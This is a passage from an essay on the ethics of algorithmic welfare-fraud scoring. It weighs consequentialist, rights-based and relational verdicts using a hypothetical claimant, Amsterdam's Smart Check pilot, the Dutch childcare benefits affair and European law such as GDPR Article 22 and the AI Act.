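Including people doesn't guarantee them influence, even when they are experts. *Understanding AI and power* (Brown, Larasati and colleagues, 2025) reports that prestigious institutions in rich countries increasingly recruit researchers from poorer countries, but that these researchers seldom gain much influence over what gets studied.

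Amsterdam's experience partly fits the criticism. Open Research Amsterdam lists Smart Check among its examples of citizen participation and credits the Participation Council with "valuable input", though the council's main advice was to stop. Elected politicians also had little say. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to start, and felt that officials were informing her rather than asking her. In January 2024, the city abolished the Participation Council, saying that an evaluation had found the arrangement wasn't working properly. Its explanation doesn't mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

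Through the consultation, the Participation Council got age removed from the model and put its objections in writing, where journalists could find them. It also stopped taking part after six months, which made it harder for the city to claim the council's consent. When Groot Wassink ended the project, he cited the risk of discrimination, which the council's members had raised 20 months earlier. It took a failed pilot as well as their advice to persuade him.

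A consultation is meaningful if it can lead the agency to drop its proposal. The agency should therefore announce beforehand which decisions are still open, and afterwards publish its answer to each objection. It should also pay people for their time. If it has already settled the label, the threshold and the suspension, and wants advice only on the wording of the letter, it should say so in the invitation, so that Maureen can decide whether to spend a morning on it.

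## How relational verdicts differ from rights-based and consequentialist ones

If Maureen spent her morning on a panel that could still change the threshold, an official would probably tell her that the scheme pays for itself. A consequentialist would want to check that claim and insist on counting the harm to people like her.

### Adding up the costs

Suppose each correct flag recovers 3,000 euros, each investigation costs 400, and each wrongful investigation does harm worth *h* euros. The agency flags 300 people and is right about 90 of them, so the net benefit is

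$$90 \times 3000 - 300 \times 400 - 210h = 150{,}000 - 210h$$

The scheme has a net benefit as long as the harm *h* is below about 714 euros. A polite inquiry would surely do less harm than that, but six weeks without income could easily do more, for example if a claimant borrows at high interest or loses her room.

A good total can hide bad decisions, though. Investigating a person with score *p* is worthwhile only if

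$$3000p - 400 - (1-p)h > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{400+h}{3000+h}$$

If *h* is 250 euros, this gives the agency's threshold of 0.2. If *h* is 700, the scheme still has a net benefit of 3,000 euros, but the agency should raise the threshold to about 0.3, because flagging people who score below that does more harm than good. Maureen scored 0.31, so the agency would flag her at either threshold.

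A thorough consequentialist would also question counting the full 3,000 euros as a benefit. When a claimant repays an overpayment, the state gains what the claimant loses, so the net benefit is the extra good the money does elsewhere, plus any deterrent effect. If that were worth half the sum, the scheme would be worthwhile only while *h* was below 71 euros.

The same arithmetic favours phoning people before stopping their money. If each call costs 30 euros, calling all 300 people costs 9,000. If the calls spare the 210 correctly paid claimants any harm, they are worth making whenever *h* is above 43 euros. If they also gave three fraudsters time to hide the evidence, the agency would lose another 9,000 euros, and *h* would have to be above 86. So a consequentialist would probably agree with Bakhtin and Buber about phoning first, but only as long as the calls prevented enough harm.

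### Claims against the agency

On a rights-based view, Maureen has claims against the agency however small *h* turns out to be. She has a claim not to suffer discrimination. Correctly paid people in Group A are twice as likely to get a letter, so the agency must show a good reason for using features such as irregular hours. She has a claim to privacy, which the agency may have breached by using the hours she reported for a purpose she didn't know about. She also has claims to an explanation and to a chance to contest the decision before it hurts her, and she got neither.

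Privacy may be a reason not to use some facts about people, even if those facts improve predictions. Lighthouse Reports investigated a European city whose system scored welfare recipients on their mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke.

Rights theorists disagree about whether the score itself is a problem. Hinsch, in *Differences That Make a Difference*, starts from a right to equal respect and concern. He distinguishes treating people *as equals* from treating them equally, and thinks wrongful discrimination is a rule-guided practice that puts unreasonable burdens on people. He doesn't count statistical profiling as wrong in itself, because everybody judges by probabilities. Orwat (2024), in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, is stricter and thinks it is already a moral problem to apply information about a group to an individual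 without examining that person's case.

Orwat relies on the German Federal Constitutional Court's principle that the state must not treat a human being as a mere object. Taken literally, this would forbid very little, since even a harsh agency addresses people as people. Orwat cites a more useful version for cases where one party depends on the other, in which the test is whether safeguards still secure the weaker party's standing as a subject. Maureen had no such safeguards for six weeks, so both writers could condemn the suspension even though they disagree about the score.

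A relational theorist looks at how the scheme changes the claimant's standing in relation to the state. Maureen had been a citizen drawing a benefit she was entitled to, but after the letter she had to prove her honesty to people who didn't have to prove anything to her. The scheme also affects the 1,700 claimants whom the agency didn't flag, because they keep their income only as long as a program detects nothing unusual about them.

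| | Consequentialist | Rights-based | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the scheme do more good than harm? | Did the agency respect each person's claims? | How do claimant and state stand towards each other? |
| Who has a complaint | Nobody in particular, if the total is bad | Each person whose claim the agency breached | Everyone the agency can treat this way |
| Useful evidence | Money recovered, costs, hardship | Reasons, notices, hearings, gaps between groups | Who has to answer to whom, and how officials treat people over time |
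| When stopping payments is acceptable | When it does more good than any alternative | When there is evidence about this person's conduct, and she can contest it | When she can answer first and the agency has to justify itself to her |

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

All three approaches condemn the best-known real case, but they disagree about what was wrong.

The Dutch state reimburses part of working parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so some repayment is normal. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authorities, who ran the scheme, began using a "risk classification model" in 2013. Its developers compared past applications that were correct with ones that weren't, and chose several dozen risk factors. Each application got points for the factors it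 met, and the total was its risk score. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

The system approved low-scoring applications automatically. It sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who saw no reasons for the score, and payments to the family stopped. Parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer. A missing signature could be enough for the authorities to reclaim everything a family had received, easily tens of thousands of euros. If parents whom officials had labelled fraudsters owed more than 3,000 euros, the authorities assumed "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking, and so refused to let them repay in instalments.

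Amnesty International doesn't blame the model for every harm in the affair. The recovery rules were just as harsh for families whom officials had picked out in other ways. The journalist Heikkila describes a mother called Leysner, whose nine-year ordeal began in 2012, before the authorities had the model. She became depressed, separated from her children's father, and sometimes had to send her son to school with a hole in his shoe.

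Nobody knows exactly how many families suffered. Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), a progress report from the finance ministry, says that 69,577 parents had applied for compensation by the end of 2025. The ministry had recognised 43,753 of them as victims and awarded them an average of about 40,400 euros each. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) cites a June 2026 report by the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the recognised parents weren't victims. The minister responsible rejected this in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), arguing that the records show only that the tax authorities sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parents replied.

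A consequentialist can describe the affair as a terrible miscalculation. The authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of looking for fraud, so they had a reason to count recoveries but not the evictions, illnesses and divorces that followed. The budget for putting things right is 11.3 billion euros, or about 258,000 euros for each recognised victim (Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, 2026). The work is due to finish by the end of 2027 but probably won't, and Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that each extra year would cost about 200 million euros.

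A consequentialist can easily condemn a scheme that caused losses on this scale. But suppose the authorities had ruined only fifty innocent families and recovered several hundred million euros from organised gangs, with no gentler method available. A consequentialist might then have to call the scheme a success, while someone taking a rights-based or relational approach would not.

Amnesty International gives the rights-based reading. It argues that using citizenship in the model was racial profiling, and that the secrecy around the model deprived parents of an effective remedy. The government replied that asking whether somebody is Dutch doesn't make nationality a risk factor. This defence is weak, because people got higher scores for not having Dutch citizenship. The charge of discrimination doesn't cover a Dutch citizen who lost everything over a missing signature, but a rights theorist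 could still say that the penalty was grossly disproportionate to the mistake.

A relational theorist would emphasise that officials presumed whole groups dishonest. When 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality came under suspicion, the authorities investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. Officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". The relational reading also applies to the Dutch citizen with the missing signature, whom the authorities treated as a cheat until proved otherwise.

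The ministry's own test for one kind of victim is relational, because all five of its criteria concern how officials dealt with a parent rather than how much money the parent lost. To decide whether officials were biased against the parent, the ministry checks whether they stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case, asked for far too many documents, ran a "zero tolerance" investigation, failed to ask for missing information, or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

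The compensation process also gives some evidence about the value of hearing people. Each parent gets a caseworker, who writes down the parent's story, explains what happened in each year and, if the parent is a victim, apologises on behalf of the government. About 14,740 parents, a third of all recognised victims, failed a quick first check but were recognised after this fuller assessment. However, the caseworkers also had more time and more information than whoever did the first check.

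If NRC is right, this trust led the state to pay 20,000 parents at least 30,000 euros each by mistake, a total of 600 million euros or more. NRC's sources say the payments delayed help for the real victims. A relational egalitarian can defend giving parents the benefit of the doubt after what the state had done to them. But the state also owes something to the people still waiting for help, and believing everybody does not treat them as equals.

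The affair also harmed victims' children, who had never applied for anything. 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), a government letter, concerns those whom the authorities took into care. According to van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a court in The Hague has held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim. Under ubuntu, these children would be at the centre of the case from the start. The ruling shows that rights can protect them too, but it came almost six years after the affair brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

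### What European law protects

European law deals with systems that classify people mainly through individual rights. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled for civil society groups that had challenged SyRI, a system that linked records from different public bodies to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The court held that the law behind SyRI failed to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting private life, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. The state had kept the risk model secret, so outsiders could not check how it worked.

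Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

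In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official click "approve" at the end. In the case, a bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, Maureen's score might count as a decision if officials nearly always followed it.

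The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of "social scoring" since February 2025. It classes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits as high-risk, so they need human oversight and an assessment of their effects on fundamental rights. These requirements, like the duty to look for bias, don't apply until December 2027. Orwat complains that the Act allows an "acceptable" level of remaining risk without making clear who decides what is acceptable. If the agency proposed a system that would wrongly flag 210 people a year, the Act wouldn't settle whether that was too many.

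Orwat also points out a practical weakness in anti-discrimination law. People who complain usually have to produce some initial evidence that they did worse than others in a comparable position. Maureen has no way of knowing who else got a letter like hers.

### Data about one person and decisions about another

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen thinks the problem with individual rights is more basic. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), she distinguishes two kinds of relation in data. A *vertical* relation connects a person with whoever collects their data, and consent, access and deletion all deal with this kind of relation. A *horizontal* relation connects people who have something in common, because data about some of them can support conclusions about the rest.

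In one of her examples, somebody shares pictures of a tattoo, and a company uses them to train recognition software. The police then use the software to identify someone else with a similar tattoo as a gang member. The first person may have agreed to the company's terms and come to no harm, but the second never dealt with the company, so they had no terms to refuse.

Maureen is in the second person's position. Suppose the agency trained its program on 5,000 old claims. If one of them was hers and she had it deleted, the formula would hardly change, and the other 4,999 would still give her a score of about 0.31. Even if nine in ten claimants withheld their files, the remaining 500 might be enough to score everybody.

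Viljoen argues that people should decide democratically which purposes justify collecting one person's data and using it to learn about others, in institutions that take account of everyone affected. Paying people for their data or giving each person stronger control over it wouldn't achieve this. She doesn't conclude that using one person's data to learn about another is wrong, and medical research depends on it.

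A rights theorist could answer that the law should protect people when somebody draws a conclusion about them, no matter whose data it came from. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed such a right in 2019, calling it a "right to reasonable inferences". This right would help Maureen, because the agency would have to show that irregular hours are a relevant and reliable sign of overpayment. So Viljoen's argument is decisive against relying on consent, but less so against individual rights in general. The right would still depend on people finding out about the inference, and it wouldn't give claimants any say over whether the agency looked for fraud or for underpayment.

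Democratic control may not protect benefit claimants, because most voters aren't on benefits and might approve a scheme that treats claimants as suspects. Viljoen wants the institutions to be egalitarian as well as democratic, but claimants who lost such a vote would still want rights they could invoke against the scheme.

### Whether relational ethics is distinct

A critic could accept most relational verdicts and still say that relational ethics adds nothing to consequentialist or rights-based ethics. A consequentialist can count good relations among the outcomes that matter, and a rights theorist can include a right to be treated as an equal.

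The consequentialist version would count it as a harm each time the state treated somebody as an inferior. That would bring its verdicts closer to relational ones, but it can still favour mistreating one person to protect others. Suppose a minister learns of Maureen's case in the first week. If he leaves her without a hearing, the scandal will force reforms that spare ten other people the same treatment. If he helps her, nothing will change. If he wants as few degrading relations as possible, he should leave her without a hearing. Metz, who rejects maximising, would object that this uses her, and Wallace would say that the agency owes the hearing to *her*.

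A consequentialist could respond by giving most weight to the agency's own acts of degradation. But Maureen and the ten others are all claimants of the same agency, so the consequentialist would also need to give special weight to what the minister does to the person in front of him now. With enough adjustments, the calculation could match every relational verdict, but only because the weights had been chosen to fit the relational theory. The consequentialist can fairly reply that if leaving Maureen without a hearing would spare ten thousand people, many of us would start to think that the minister should do it.

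Relational ethics is harder to distinguish from a right to be treated as an equal, because two well-known theories of discrimination come close to such a right. Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that drawing distinctions between people is wrong when it *demeans* them, that is, treats them as having lower moral worth. Whether a distinction demeans people depends on its social meaning and on the power of whoever draws it, not on what they intended. A rule that Black people must sit at the back of the bus demeans them, while a rule that people whose names begin with A must sit on the left demeans nobody.

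Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) traces the wrong of discrimination to a failure to respect people as persons. Such respect includes giving proper weight to their interests and treating them as individuals who have made choices about their own lives. Using statistics about a person isn't necessarily disrespectful in the second sense, but it would be if the agency relied on the pattern in Maureen's hours and ignored what it could easily learn about why she had changed them.

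Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, applies a modified version of Eidelson's theory to algorithms. He argues that bias and inaccuracy don't fully explain why algorithmic discrimination is wrong, because it can also express a demeaning message and reinforce a stigma that leads people to treat one another worse. The theory also explains why a program that disadvantages an odd group, such as owners of red cars, may not be objectionable, which is very close to Kong's view.

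Relational theorists can reply that these theories are relational ones expressed in terms of rights or respect. We can't explain what a right to be treated as an equal entitles someone to without describing how equals stand to one another, and Hellman can't identify a demeaning rule without looking at who has power over whom. This reply seems correct, but it also helps rights theorists. If the content of the right is relational, then people can hold relational claims as rights, and much of the dispute is about which concept comes first. Anderson's demand that equals justify themselves to one another fits easily in a theory of rights, and so does the dialogical demand for a hearing.

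Other parts of relational ethics are harder to turn into rights. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two ideas of respect. Kantian respect responds to a moral capacity that everybody shares, so it sets aside what makes each person different. The philosopher Robin Dillon's "care respect" responds to particular people and their needs, and involves "recognizing our power to make and unmake each other as persons". The agency could give Maureen notice, reasons and a hearing without any official ever wondering what she was living on. She might have a right to a minimum income, but it would be strange to claim a right to be noticed by an official.

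Seymour and colleagues also discuss Charles Mills, who thought that Kantian respect assumes a "colorless" person and so overlooks racism. Mills wanted to keep the idea but revise it to require people to resist the habits of disrespect that racism had left in them. Anyone applying a rights theory revised in this way would need to know a great deal about how groups have treated one another. Relational theorists would therefore have little reason to object that it ignores relations, even though it would still be a theory of rights.

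Some wrongs also breach no particular person's claim, such as discouraging a whole neighbourhood from applying for benefits. So the critic is right about some of relational ethics, but not about care, or about practices that weaken people's standing without breaching any one person's rights.

### Cases where the verdicts diverge

The theories agree on a good deal. Under all of them, the treatment of the Dutch parents was wrong, and Maureen's agency should correct a misleading form before investigating the people who filled it in. They differ more on the following schemes.

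| Scheme | Consequentialist | Rights-based | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose 300 claims for review by lot | Against | For | Mostly for |
| Use claimants' data, without asking, to find and contact people who are underpaid | For | Doubtful | For, if people can decline |
| Stop payments without a hearing, using a score that never errs | For | Against | Against |
| Visit every claimant on one poor estate each year, with proper notice and a right of appeal | For, if it pays | Hard to fault | Against |
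| Score everyone in secret, only to choose which files to reread | For | Against | Divided |

Reviewing 300 claimants chosen by lottery would cost 120,000 euros and recover about 67,500, since only 7.5% of claimants are overpaid and the reviews would find 22 or 23 of them. The agency would lose 52,500 euros, not counting the harm to claimants. A consequentialist could support the lottery only if it deterred a lot of fraud. Relational egalitarians might think the money well spent, because a random draw accuses nobody. But they would find it hard to explain this to underpaid claimants who could have had the 52,500 euros. Using a score to select claimants and then making a friendly phone call would probably be a better use of the money.

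The search for underpaid people shows that relational verdicts aren't always the strictest. A rights theorist might object that claimants never agreed to this use of their data, and that the agency could later turn the same program against them. Most relational theorists would worry less about consent if the agency was helping people get what it owed them. But they should take the second objection seriously, because the relation would change completely if the fraud team obtained the list.

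On the poor estate, every inspector is courteous, gives notice and explains the right to appeal. If the estate is ethnically mixed, the visits may not discriminate against a protected group, and a single short visit is only a small burden. A relational egalitarian would still object that the state inspects these people year after year and never visits better-off claimants across the road. Rights theorists could extend discrimination to cover poverty, as some legal systems do, but they would have to add a new right to explain an objection that the relational theory already explains.

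The secret score is a problem for any theory that locates the wrong in what people communicate. Sahlgren accepts that, on his account, secret algorithmic discrimination may in some limited cases be morally neutral, because nobody receives a demeaning message and no stigma spreads. He adds that secrecy can still be wrong on other grounds, since trust and accountability depend on transparency. Relational theorists would disagree about the case. A follower of Bakhtin might find little to object to, because rereading a file doesn't settle anything about the person. But an egalitarian who worries about domination would say that officials now have more power over the claimants, who are worse off for not knowing it.
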